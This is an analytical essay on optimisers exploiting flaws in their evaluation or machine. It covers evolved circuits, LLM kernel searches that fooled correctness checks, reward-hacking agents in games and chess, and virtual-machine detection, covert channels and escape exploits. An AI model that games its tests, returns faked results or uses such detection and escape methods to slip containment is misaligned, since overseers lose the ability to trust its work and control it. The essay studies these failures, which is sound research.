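Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved time by calculating the motion of small bodies in coarser time steps. The robots evolved to be only a few cells in size. Between steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground, and the force the simulator applied to push them out added energy that the robots used to vibrate across the floor.

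In a 1997 class tournament at the University of Texas, programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored copies of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

The clearest case of tampering comes from GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. Its scorer compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran, and with nothing to compare against, the scorer gave full marks to that candidate and all of its peers. Selection therefore did not favor the candidate that had deleted the files over broken programs that had not. A single random act of tampering made the scores useless without the behavior having to spread.

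These stories are more reliable than folklore because the researchers involved told them first-hand and became co-authors of the collection. But the stories don't show how often experiments exploit bugs. Lehman and colleagues appealed for them on mailing lists and chose what they call a "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. A hundred stories could come from 100,000 experiments in which one in a thousand exploited a bug, or from 1,000 experiments in which one in ten did.

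Publication habits bias the record in the other direction. Researchers who find a bug usually fix it, rerun the experiment and publish only the final result, so many cases go unpublished. The anecdotes show that blind selection can exploit number formats, memory and files, but not how often it does.

Later accounts also change some details. Lehman and colleagues write that Thompson's circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, but Thompson measured just a slight flicker outside a 10-degree range. Layzell's oscillator experiment had 20 runs, but Bird and Layzell don't say how many produced a radio.

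### When a language model proposes the changes

Program search now often uses a language model in place of random mutation. The model proposes new versions of a program, a scorer runs them, and the best versions go into the model's next prompt. Much of this work tries to speed up programs for graphics chips (GPUs), because AI companies spend so much running them. Correctness and speed both seem easy to measure automatically.

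In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI released a system of this kind, the AI CUDA Engineer. The company reported a median speed-up of 1.52 times on 186 of the 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark, and more than 50 times on a few operations. Outsiders then failed to reproduce some of the gains. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the programs found that a memory flaw in the evaluation code had let some of them avoid the correctness check, so they could run fast without producing correct answers. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that such a search can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

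Sakana AI's researchers later audited the benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of the search on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. They then excluded flawed tasks, such as those whose outputs barely depended on the inputs or whose reference programs were needlessly slow. Their lists of flawed tasks include nearly 90 of the 200. The average speed-up on the rest was 1.49 times.

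Some of the excluded results are hard to call cheating. In one task, the reference program multiplied by a matrix that was zero everywhere except on its diagonal, and included the zeros in the calculation. A program that skipped them ran 51 times faster and gave the right answer. In another task, the last steps of the calculation always produced the same number, so a program that wrote in a constant at that point was correct and ran 124 times faster. Neither program would be much use, but the fault was in the tasks.

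*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) comes closer to measuring cheating. Its researchers gave three OpenAI models 59 KernelBench tasks and 40 attempts at each, then put every program through three checks:

- The first compared the measured time with the shortest time the chip could physically need, and rejected programs that were more than 10% faster than that.
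- In the second, a language model read the code and looked for missing or faked work.
- The third rejected programs that only called existing library functions, since the task was to write new code.

The table compares their results with those of Lange and colleagues. The two GPT rows give geometric means for agents that could write in a compact language for GPU code.

| Search | Speed-up without the exclusion | Speed-up with it | Main thing excluded |
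|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's later system, 200 tasks | 3.13× | 1.49× | Flawed tasks |
| GPT-5-mini, 59 tasks | 2.28× | 1.27× | Programs that only called library functions |
| GPT-5.2, 59 tasks | 5.34× | 2.85× | Programs that skipped or faked the work |

Only the last row is mostly about cheating, which nearly doubled the apparent speed-up there. The physical limit caught few fake programs, because most were not fast enough to look impossible. GPT-5.2 was especially prone to returning stored or constant answers. The reviewing model flagged this between 104 and 139 times per set-up, out of a possible 2,360 attempts, but rarely flagged it in the weaker models. The researchers think that building a stored result that passes the correctness check takes reasoning the weaker models lack. They also report 306 rejected programs for GPT-5.2 and 113 for GPT-5-mini, but those totals come from different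 set-ups and are a poor basis for comparison.

Once an agent had found a shortcut, its later attempts tended to inherit it. Telling the model not to cheat did not work reliably. When GPT-5-mini received such instructions, the number of programs that only called library functions fell in all four set-ups, in one case from 345 to 51. The number that faked work fell in two set-ups but rose in the other two, in one case from 50 to 95. Agents that had to follow a structured series of planning steps cheated much less.

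The same researchers applied similar checks to Sakana AI's original archive. They found at least one program that passed for 52 of the 59 tasks, and the fastest such program for each task gave an average speed-up of 1.13 times. A language model made these judgments from the code alone, so some are probably wrong.

Selection can also act on the model that writes the programs. *Kevin* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write GPU programs. Its developers found reward hacking "prevalent", including programs that copied the reference code, and added strict rules to reject them. Training can put such a trick into the model's weights, where it remains after the bad program is deleted. In a search, deleting the program removes the trick unless the model proposes it again.

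Most of this cheating exploits a weak test rather than the machine underneath. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to its own benchmark, lists the common patterns. Several involve writing the required GPU code without using it, or not writing it at all. One does involve the machine, because a program that computes nothing passes due to how the checking code reuses memory. Sakana AI's flaw also involved the evaluator's memory, so it resembles the landing controller's overflow.

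These cases are weaker evidence about blind selection than Thompson's circuit, because the proposals come from a model trained on a lot of text about GPUs and how people test code. We can't tell from a winning program whether the model expected to fool the checker or made a mistake that happened to score well. But random mutation would be very unlikely to produce a GPU program that stores a correct answer and returns it at the right moment, whereas GPT-5.2 did something similar about one time in twenty.

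### Selecting on more than one machine

Thompson's chip and Layzell's board met the four conditions for exploiting a substrate even though there was no knowledge anywhere in the system, because discovery came from random changes. The designs fitted the particular machine and room where they evolved, because the score did not reward them for working anywhere else.

Lange and colleagues found something similar when they tested their optimized GPU programs on input sizes that the search had never used. Two programs for simple operations lost some of their advantage, while one for a more complex block of a neural network kept it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* builds in this kind of test by holding back a set of real tasks from the agents, so that gains on the visible score can be compared with gains on the real objective.

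Thompson's proposed remedy was to vary the machine during evolution. Each circuit would run on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and its score would depend on all of them. Exploiting a quirk of one chip would then raise the score only a little, but exploiting a quirk shared by all ten would still help. The remedy should therefore make exploits both rarer and more robust.

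In an experiment from Lehman and colleagues' collection, Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

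Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one, so the organisms could no longer tell the two apart. Some tasks sped up their copying, and the organisms evolved to perform these only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the main environment. Ofria finally stopped them by tracking copying speeds in the main environment and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

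## Video games: what people found and what trained agents found

Video games allow a fairly direct comparison of what people and trained agents find beneath the intended interface, because both can play the same game on the same console. People have made a console run programs they wrote, using only a controller. Trained agents have found scoring bugs and flaws in simulated physics, but nothing that reaches nearly as far into the machine.

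### Running a program through a controller

A console's memory holds only numbers. Some are data, such as Mario's position or which buttons are down, and others are instructions for the processor. On an old console, nothing marks a number as one or the other. The processor runs whatever is at its current place in memory as the next instruction. In normal play this is always part of the game's own program, but a bug can send the processor somewhere else. If the numbers there depend on what the player has done, the player is in effect writing a program, which is called arbitrary code execution.

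The best-known example is *Super Mario World*, a game for the Super Nintendo. In January 2014, *Submission #4156* (Masterjun, 2014) presented a tool-assisted run of the game, which is a list of button presses prepared frame by frame for a machine to play back. The list covers 8,726 frames, or about two minutes and 25 seconds. At a charity event that month, the game appeared to freeze and then turned into versions of *Pong* and *Snake*. According to a reader's comment under Hackaday's *Teaching Mario to Play Pong and Snake Through Innumerable Exploits* (2014), the apparent freeze was deliberate, and the console had started to run the state of the controller buttons as instructions. People could then play the new games live, which showed that they weren't a recording (TASBot, *AGDQ 2014*).

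Two years later, a player called SethBling did something similar by hand. Fortune (2016) quotes SethBling's account of using a series of glitches to put 331 bytes of instructions, a version of the phone game *Flappy Bird*, into the console's memory. Kill Screen's *The hacker pulling off SNES glitches that only machines were supposed to do* describes this as the first time a human had managed it on an unmodified console, and credits another player, Jeffw356, with an earlier discovery that led to it.

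The live attempt took about an hour and a half. CGMagazine's *YouTuber Manually Creates Flappy Bird in Super Mario World* reports that a flawless attempt would have taken about an hour, and that even a tiny mistake could crash the game. Someone who enters each byte correctly 99% of the time would enter all 331 correctly about once in 28 attempts.

### The weird machine

Security researchers call what SethBling programmed a "weird machine". Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a talk that described exploitation as finding a machine inside the target and programming it through crafted inputs. In his 2017 paper *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Thomas Dullien set out to define such terms precisely, because they had mostly been folklore among exploit writers.

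Dullien starts from the machine the programmer meant to build, which has a set of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose a game stores what its hero is doing in one byte, with 0 for standing, 1 for walking, 2 for jumping and 3 for falling. A byte can hold 256 values, so 252 of them mean nothing in the game. If a bug puts a 7 there, the processor keeps applying the game's instructions to a value nobody wrote them to handle. Dullien calls this a weird state. The player's inputs still move the console from one state to the next, but by rules nobody chose. Those states and rules make up the weird machine, and an exploit is a program for it.

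A weird machine has no manual, and its rules depend on details of the game's code and sometimes of the console's chips. Anyone who wants to program it has to work out those rules by reading the code or experimenting. An ordinary player learns very little about the code or the chips from a crash.

### What the finders had that a player lacks

Finding a use for a crash can take expert work. In March 2025, a player posted a clip of a crash that happened during ordinary play of *The Lost Levels*, the 1986 Japanese sequel to *Super Mario Bros.* The game was almost 39 years old. GamesRadar's *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game* reports that once speedrunners (people who try to finish games as fast as possible) found the crash, they needed only days to replicate it and use it to jump to the ending.

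One of those experts, threecreepio, then checked whether the original *Super Mario Bros.* allowed the same thing, confident that it didn't. From April to October, threecreepio tried every arrangement of enemies the game would produce, and repeatedly gave up. On Christmas Day 2025, four people set up a chat to work on the problem. They and others eventually got arbitrary code execution working on Nintendo's disk version of the game.

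They had a disassembly, a readable listing of the instructions recovered from the game. They also had emulators, programs that imitate the console on an ordinary computer and can display its memory at any moment. With the disassembly, threecreepio could look up what a given change to the game would do without playing it.

An emulator can also save the complete state of the console and return to it. A team member, OnehundredthCoin, needed to know what each of the 256 possible values of a certain byte would do. A program tried each value from the same saved state, which left about 20 worth a closer look. If each trial had needed five minutes of play to set up, doing this by hand would have taken more than 21 hours, assuming no mistakes.

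Tool-assisted runs often record how many times their makers went back to a saved state. Masterjun's 2014 run has 7,536 of these "rerecords", nearly one for every frame. *Submission #10588* (IgorOliveira66X, 2026) lists 74,172 for a *Super Mario World* showcase lasting two hours and 42 minutes.

The community was probably as important as the tools. The team lacked knowledge of how the console's graphics chip behaves in an obscure situation, which OnehundredthCoin had just studied in detail while writing an emulator. OnehundredthCoin joined only after hearing on a livestream that the exploit was close but impossible. SethBling also built on other people's work. The Next Web's *Watch Flappy Bird get coded into Super Mario World* (2016) notes that the feat relied on many glitches that speedrunners had found over the decades.

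The 2026 exploit depends on the hardware too. The console's processor and graphics chip each follow a clock, and the two clocks line up in one of four ways when someone switches the console on. Some of these alignments can make the exploit fail, and different consoles of the same type behave differently. The team has made it work on original hardware at least three times, but can't do so reliably. Thompson's evolved circuit also depended on its particular chip, but the people involved in the exploit could largely explain why it depended on the hardware.

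Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026) points out that setting up the exploit takes longer than beating the game normally. Kosmic, the speedrunner who organized the research, said it was mostly about the achievement of making the exploit possible.

### What agents found by playing

Q*bert is an arcade game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used evolution strategies, a form of selection, to train neural networks to play it and seven other Atari games. Each round made 798 copies of a network with small random changes to its 1.7 million weights, had each copy play one game, and then shifted the network towards a weighted average of the 50 best copies. The networks' only input was small greyscale images of the screen.

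One network found a bug. It completed the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The game didn't move on to the second level. The cubes started to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why the game did this.

This network averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, against 16,673 and 5,137 for the networks from the other two training runs. Eight of the games account for almost all of its points, and the other 22 ended with low scores. The games differed only in their starting conditions, such as a short random delay, but that was enough to break the trick most of the time. A network that had learned how the bug works should have been able to set it up again after a delay, so this one seems to have exploited the bug without learning how it works.

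Another Q*bert network found a form of reward hacking that needed no bug. It jumped off the pyramid when an enemy was close behind, so that the enemy followed and died. The network lost a life each time, but the points for killing the enemy earned it a new one, and it repeated the cycle indefinitely.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), used a physics simulator instead of a console. One team of agents hid and another looked for them in a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. After a preparation period, the hiders got a reward of 1 at each step if they were all out of sight and −1 if any seeker saw any of them. The seekers got the opposite reward. The agents got no reward for touching the objects.

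After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected no new strategies after this. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to use a locked ramp to get on top of a box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because an agent could push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, and if it was holding the box underneath it, the box moved too. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

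At 240 steps per game, 380 million games is about 91 billion steps. Competition probably mattered as much as the amount of practice. The seekers had little to gain from surfing until the hiders blocked the ordinary way in, over the ramps. Baker and colleagues also saw hiders flee the play area behind a shield of boxes, and agents exploit inaccuracies in the simulated physics.

The agents' knowledge of this world seems to have been narrow. When Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, they did slightly better on three than agents starting from scratch. But they learned slightly more slowly on a task that required building a shelter from boxes, which hiders had done millions of times. The researchers think that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse easily.

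The program in the oldest of these examples came closest to having the tools the human finders used. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays games for the original Nintendo console. From a short recording of a person playing, it finds numbers in the console's memory that tend to go up. It also finds groups of numbers that tend to go up when compared in order of importance, so if the level number rises, it doesn't matter that Mario's position has gone back to the start. The program then uses an emulator to try many possible continuations and picks one that makes these numbers go up.

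The method worked well on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and badly on *Tetris*. The program stacked the pieces carelessly until it was about to lose, then exploited the controller's pause button and left the game paused. Every other continuation led to the end of the game, so pausing was the best option it could find. The program could read the game's whole memory and return to saved states, but it used these abilities only to measure progress and compare short sequences of future play. It had no way to work out why a number in memory changed.

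### Comparing the two lists

| Discovery | Deepest layer involved | Exactness required | Reward along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Super Mario World*, 2014 and 2016 | The processor, running the player's instructions | Thousands of frames of prepared input, or about an hour by hand with almost no room for error | None from the game |
| *Super Mario Bros.*, 2026 | The processor and the timing of the graphics chip | A long setup that still fails on some attempts | None from the game |
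| Q*bert bug | The game's program | Unknown, but it worked in about eight games out of 30 | Points from the first jumps onwards |
| Box surfing | The environment's rules for movement | A few moves, with room for error | A reward at every step with a hider in view |
| Pausing *Tetris* | None below the controls | One button press | The numbers stop getting worse |

The differences fit the earlier calculations about exploration, in which random search finds short exploits, or long ones that give rewards along the way. But the agents' discoveries were shallower, easier to carry out and better rewarded than people's, so the comparison can't show which of the three columns matters most.

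People also had different incentives. Arbitrary code execution would have been very useful to a score-seeking agent that knew about it, because a program running on the console could set the score to anything. But finding it involves crashing the game, and an agent usually gets no reward for a crash and has no reason in training to find out why it happened. The speedrunners treated a crash as a clue and spent a year investigating it, with no prospect of a better time.

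Masterjun could also choose different buttons for every frame. Chrabaszcz and colleagues followed the usual practice of letting the network choose an action only once every four frames in most games and repeating it in between. Most of these agents therefore could not carry out an exploit that requires different inputs on consecutive frames, however long they trained.

### The agents were small and had read nothing

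One could object that the comparison is unfair to the agents. The Q*bert network had 1.7 million weights and the hide-and-seek agents had 1.6 million, far fewer than a modern language model has, and their training included no text about processors or memory. A person given only Q*bert and no other information would probably not have discovered arbitrary code execution either. Millions of people played *Super Mario Bros.* over 40 years without finding it, and the people who did find it had tools that let them see what the game was doing internally.

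I think the objection is mostly right. The game experiments are good evidence of what training finds through play alone, but they are poor evidence of what a system could find if it had read the speedrunners' explanations and could use their tools.

Language models already have some of these abilities. *From 8086 to AI* (Astbury, 2026) describes using GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, to rebuild the 1989 shooting game *Xenon 2* for the web without source code, using only the program file for an old PC version. The work involved disassembling the file's machine code and identifying its routines and data structures, much as speedrunners do. *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities* (Takahashi, July 2026) reports Fiedler's warning that AI can now find security bugs in games.

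Even so, as of early December 2026, there seems to be no published case of an AI agent reaching arbitrary code execution in a video game. *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things* (Thacker, 2026) describes the closest case, from August. Thacker directed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue to look for bugs in *NetHack*, a dungeon game with public source code. Within a few hours, the model found a memory bug that could crash the game on demand. Thacker used the bug to duplicate valuable items and reached the top of a public server's leaderboard with 29,926,212 points. The server's developers fixed the bug during the run.

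Thacker doesn't claim to have used the bug to run any code, and a person chose the target and the goal. But the model found the bug without needing a lucky sequence of moves or any points along the way, which no Atari agent could have done. An expert player had suspected a problem in the same part of the program a year earlier, so the model did something that skilled people also do, only faster.

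Language models are less impressive when they have to improve their play by trial and error. *SpeedrunBench*, a 2026 preprint by Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, tested models on ten games. Playing *Pokémon Blue* from the screen, the best model, Claude Opus 5, took 160,021 frames to win the first badge, while the human record is about 40,435. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol started from a very fast run of *Super Mario Bros.* that a person made in 2003. After 200 rounds of edits, it had saved three frames, or a twentieth of a second.

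Fujinuma and colleagues report no code execution, but their test wasn't designed to detect it. In the editing tests, a model submitted a list of inputs and got back either the time the run reached its goal or a notice that it had failed. It had no disassembly and couldn't view the console's memory. More trials improved the results a lot. When models could run the game as often as they liked in each round, one came close to the human record on the first level of *Super Mario Land*.

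The models' training data probably mattered too. Fujinuma and colleagues compared *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*, an obscure open-source game of the same type. Starting from a working run, the best model cut the time by 24.4% in *Pokémon* but only 5.9% in *Tuxemon*, where four of the 11 models never reached the goal. Differences in difficulty or in the starting runs may explain part of the gap, but it is harder for them to explain why the models also ranked differently in the two games.

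This makes it hard to design a clean test. The speedrunners have published detailed accounts of their exploits, so a model that reproduced one in *Super Mario World* might only be following instructions it had read. A better test would use an obscure game with a bug that nobody has written about, and give the model a disassembler, an emulator and plenty of time. Outside games, *ExploitGym* already tests whether agents can turn known flaws in software into unauthorized code execution.

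SethBling had to use the controller because he had no other way to change the console's memory. A model with access to the computer that runs the emulator may not need any of this, because the emulator stores that memory as data that a program with the right permissions can change directly. Some language models have taken this kind of shortcut at chess by altering the stored position of the pieces.

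## Virtual machines: fifty years of isolation and its failures

A virtual machine resembles the speedrunners' emulators, but people also rely on it to keep the programs inside away from the real computer. Engineers call the virtual machine the guest and the real computer the host. Security researchers have attacked the barrier between them for decades, and their results show how well it hides the host from an intelligent adversary. The barrier fails if a program in the guest detects that its computer is virtual, or if the program escapes, meaning that it reads or changes something outside the guest.

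### What isolation was supposed to mean

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Designers already knew how to stop such a program from opening the customer's other files. It was harder to stop the program from sending its owner the data it needed for its work, and Lampson called this the confinement problem.

The program might save the data in a file, send it in a message, or hide a few bits in the bill for its services, since its owner gets a copy. It might also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program can read the data from changes in speed. Lampson called this last method a covert channel, because system load isn't meant to carry information. A side channel works similarly, except that nobody sends the information on purpose.

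Noise slows a covert channel down but doesn't close it. Suppose a program sends 1,000 signals a second, each standing for a 0 or a 1, and the receiver reads each one correctly with probability *p*. Each signal can then carry at most

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. If *p* is 0.51, barely better than guessing, this comes to about 0.0003 bits per signal, and a 256-bit encryption key gets through in about 15 minutes. If *p* falls to 0.505, the key takes about an hour.

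Lampson considered it impractical to prevent leaks by forbidding the program to call any other program. Even the routine sharing of processor time and memory can leak information. The operating system could instead fix the program's effect on the computer in advance, by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. Lampson warned that this might be inefficient, and doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty".

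In 1974, Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg defined a virtual machine as an efficient, isolated duplicate of a real one. They set three requirements:

- A program has essentially the same effect in the virtual machine as on the real one.
- The real processor runs most of the program's instructions directly, so little speed is lost.
- The program can use only what the hypervisor has allocated to it, and the hypervisor can take resources back.

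They also proved that a processor can support such a machine if it stops and hands control to the hypervisor whenever an ordinary program tries an instruction that reads or changes the processor's control settings. The Cooperative Computing Lab's *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades* calls this theorem the most important result in computer science "ever to be persistently ignored".

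The definition required a program to behave the same in a virtual machine, except that it might run at a different speed or have fewer resources. The proof also left out input and output devices. Timing and shared resources later became the main ways to detect a virtual machine, and devices became a common way to escape one.

### Telling a virtual machine from a real one

In November 2004, Joanna Rutkowska published Red Pill, a tiny program that used a single instruction to detect virtual machines on Pentium processors. The name refers to the pill in *The Matrix* that wakes people from a simulated world. Rutkowska acknowledged in her announcement, quoted in *VMWare Detection?* (Polazzo, 2004), that someone else had found the trick first.

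The instruction returns the location in memory of one of the operating system's tables. The host and the guest each need such a table, so the guest's is in an unusual place. The University of Calgary's *Virtual Machine Fingerprinting* compares this to waking up and finding that your home address is two blocks away. If Popek and Goldberg's condition had been met, the hypervisor would have intercepted the instruction and returned the expected address. *Generically Determining the Prescence of Virtual Machines* (valsmith, 2006) reported that checking the table's location wasn't a foolproof test on computers with several processors.

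Fixing one instruction removes only one of the clues that a program is running in a virtual machine. In 2007, Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues argued in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* that a program designed to detect virtual machines could detect any practical one. Some clues are odd combinations of hardware. VMware's software always imitated one old chipset, so a guest might have two AMD processors and 8 gigabytes of memory on an Intel motherboard from the 1990s.

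Developers can imitate newer hardware more easily than they can hide that guest and hypervisor share a processor. A processor has a small store for recent translations of memory addresses, and the hypervisor takes up some of it. Garfinkel and colleagues wrote a program that measured the store's size twice, once normally and once while repeatedly causing the hypervisor to run. In a virtual machine, the second measurement was smaller.

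Timing is even harder to disguise. Reading a setting from a real device might take 100 processor cycles, while reading it from a virtual device may take only one, because the setting may already be in the processor's cache. Other operations are slower in a virtual machine because the hypervisor has to intervene, and the delays for some memory accesses can differ a thousandfold. The hypervisor could falsify the guest's clock, but the guest can detect delays without a clock by running two kinds of operation side by side, only one of which involves the hypervisor, and comparing how many of each finish.

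To get every such comparison right, the hypervisor would have to simulate the whole computer cycle by cycle. Garfinkel and colleagues put the slowdown at about 25,000 times, so a second of work would take nearly seven hours. The guest could then detect the delay through almost any contact with the outside world, and more careful simulation would make the delay longer.

Processor makers added support for virtual machines, which removed many of the obvious clues that a program was running in one, but not the timing differences. In 2016, *Detecting Hardware-Assisted Virtualization* reported detecting all 31 of the public malware-analysis sandboxes it tested, as well as a commercial sandbox with features meant to prevent detection.

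A program may gain little from detecting that it is in a virtual machine. Garfinkel and colleagues expected malware authors to stop caring about detection, because malware that refuses to run in virtual machines misses a growing share of real targets. An AI agent that detects a virtual machine can't conclude that someone is testing it, since a lot of ordinary work happens in virtual machines. The digital organisms in Ofria's experiment had a more reliable clue that they were being tested, because only the test environment always supplied the same inputs.

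### How guests have escaped

A guest needs a screen, a disk and a network card, which a program on the host usually has to imitate. Ormandy (2007), in *On virtualisation*, summarized a survey of ways to break out of virtual machines and reported that most involved flaws in these imitation devices. Ormandy called virtual machines "just another layer of software" at a time when people tended to think of them as impenetrable. An imitation graphics card is a program on the host, so if it mishandles a bad request, it can affect the host, whereas the damage from the same mistake in a real card is usually limited to the computer it is in.

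Such mistakes can last for years. In 2015, Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike found VENOM, a flaw in code that imitated a floppy disk controller. CrowdStrike's *VENOM Vulnerability* (2015) dates the flaw to 2004. The code was part of QEMU, an open-source emulator, and two major hypervisors, Xen and KVM, relied on it. The failed assumption was that a device hardly anyone used could do no harm. Help Net Security's *11-year-old VM escape bug opens host machines to compromise* notes that new virtual machines still got a floppy controller by default.

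Some security products run suspected malware in a virtual machine to see what it does, and CrowdStrike warned that malware could have used VENOM to attack the product examining it. Nobody had seen an attack using the flaw before patches were ready. According to Ubuntu's *VENOM* (2015), Ubuntu Linux could run QEMU under a restricted account with an additional security profile, which would have limited the host access of a guest that took over QEMU.

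In 2017, Pwn2Own, an annual hacking contest, offered $100,000 for an escape from a virtual machine, CIO reported. Two Chinese teams succeeded on the last day, and *The Results* (Childs, 2017) describes the first success as the contest's first complete escape. The organizers paid that team $105,000 and the other $100,000. One attack began in a web browser inside the guest and got through every layer down to the host, so the assumption that one attacker wouldn't get through several layers had failed. Ten years after Ormandy's survey, VMware traced a flaw used in that attack to its virtual graphics device, eWeek reported. The attack ran in 90 seconds, though the team wouldn't say how long its research had taken.

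Memory chips store bits as electric charge in tiny cells, and heavy use of one row of cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows. These disturbance errors, known as Rowhammer, can break isolation even if the hypervisor's code has no mistakes, because hypervisors relied on the assumption that a program can change only the memory it writes to. In *Flip Feng Shui*, Razavi, Gras and colleagues (2016) used these errors to change another guest's memory. VUSec's *Flip Feng Shui*, a summary from the same research group, explains that the attack also relied on the host keeping only one copy of memory pages that are identical in several guests, which is a common way to save space. Sharing a copy is safe if the hypervisor detects every change to it, but it doesn't detect disturbance errors.

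Thompson suspected a similar coupling between neighbouring cells in his evolved circuit. Evolution used it without any theory of the chip, whereas people turned Rowhammer into an attack because they understood how memory works. Newer chips haven't eliminated Rowhammer. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) cites an attack on DDR5, the latest widely used type of memory. *A Simulation-based Evaluation Framework for Inter-VM RowHammer Mitigation Techniques* (2025) cites another attack, from 2025, that breaks KVM's isolation.

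In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in processors themselves. A fast processor guesses which instructions come next, runs them early, and discards the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work still changes what is in the processor's fast memory, and a program can detect the change by timing its own operations. Designers had assumed that the discarded work would leave no usable trace.

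Processor makers then tried to stop one program from influencing the guesses a processor makes for another. In 2025, a team at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape. Openwall (2025) quotes the team's finding that the part of AMD's Zen processors that makes these guesses could not distinguish host from guest. The abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)* describes the processor makers' isolation as incomplete. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says existing measures can address the problem on Intel processors.

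VUSec's *Training Solo*, also from 2025, argued that even perfect isolation of this kind would not be enough. Its attacks read protected memory on Intel processors at up to 17 kilobytes a second. Reading a gigabyte at that rate would take more than 16 hours, but reading a 256-bit key would take about two milliseconds if the attacker knew where it was. Such attacks only read data, but a stolen password or key may give the attacker further access.

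Five disclosures from the second half of 2026 undermine a more basic assumption, that a guest can reach only the memory its hypervisor has allocated to it:

- In August, Hyunwoo Kim disclosed a flaw that had been in KVM's memory-translation code since 2020. Fikar, in *Zapscape*, reports that someone with full control of a guest could take over the entire host.
- In September, The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) described a flaw on ARM processors that exposes host memory when the host allows virtual machines to run inside virtual machines.
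- In October, a guest read host memory in the live sandboxes of Vercel, a web-hosting company, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026).
- In November, researchers read 127 gigabytes of a cloud company's host memory from a guest. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) says that this flaw affects AMD computers that allow nested virtual machines.
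- Also in November, The Hacker News' *Xen Hypervisor Flaws Let One Malicious VM Read and Write Any Other* (2026) reported two flaws in Xen that exposed even the memory of the privileged virtual machine that manages the others.

Antipov (2026), in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root*, reports that Vercel confirmed a full escape, while The Hacker News specifies that researchers ran code on the host only in a laboratory. Vercel's sandboxes used Firecracker, a stripped-down program for running virtual machines, which had withstood a similar test a month earlier. Firecracker imitates very few devices, so it avoids most of the flaws that Ormandy described, but it still depends on the host's Linux kernel, which contained the October flaw.

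### What guest and host share

All these failures involved something that the guest shared with the host or with another guest: a device, memory or the processor. This is partly a matter of logic, because a program can't affect a computer with which it shares nothing. It is more informative that each major kind of sharing has failed at some point, including kinds that involve no mistake in the hypervisor. Sharing less is possible, but it usually costs something:

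| What they share | A way to share less | The cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation devices | Remove the ones the guest doesn't need | Some software no longer works |
| Memory chips | Keep guests in physically separate regions, with no merged pages | Fewer guests fit on each computer |
| The processor | Clear its stored guesses at every switch, or give each guest its own processor | Lower speed or more hardware |
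| The hypervisor's memory management | Turn off complex features such as nested virtual machines | Users who need those features go without |

These are versions of the trade-off Lampson and Lipner described in the 1970s. Cloud companies use virtual machines largely because sharing saves money, so they have a reason to keep doing it.

The pattern also reflects where people looked for flaws. Perez-Botero, Szefer and Lee (2013) sorted reported flaws in Xen and KVM by the hypervisor function that made them possible. Both hypervisors have public code, which makes flaws easier to find, and a part with few reported flaws may just have had fewer people examining it.

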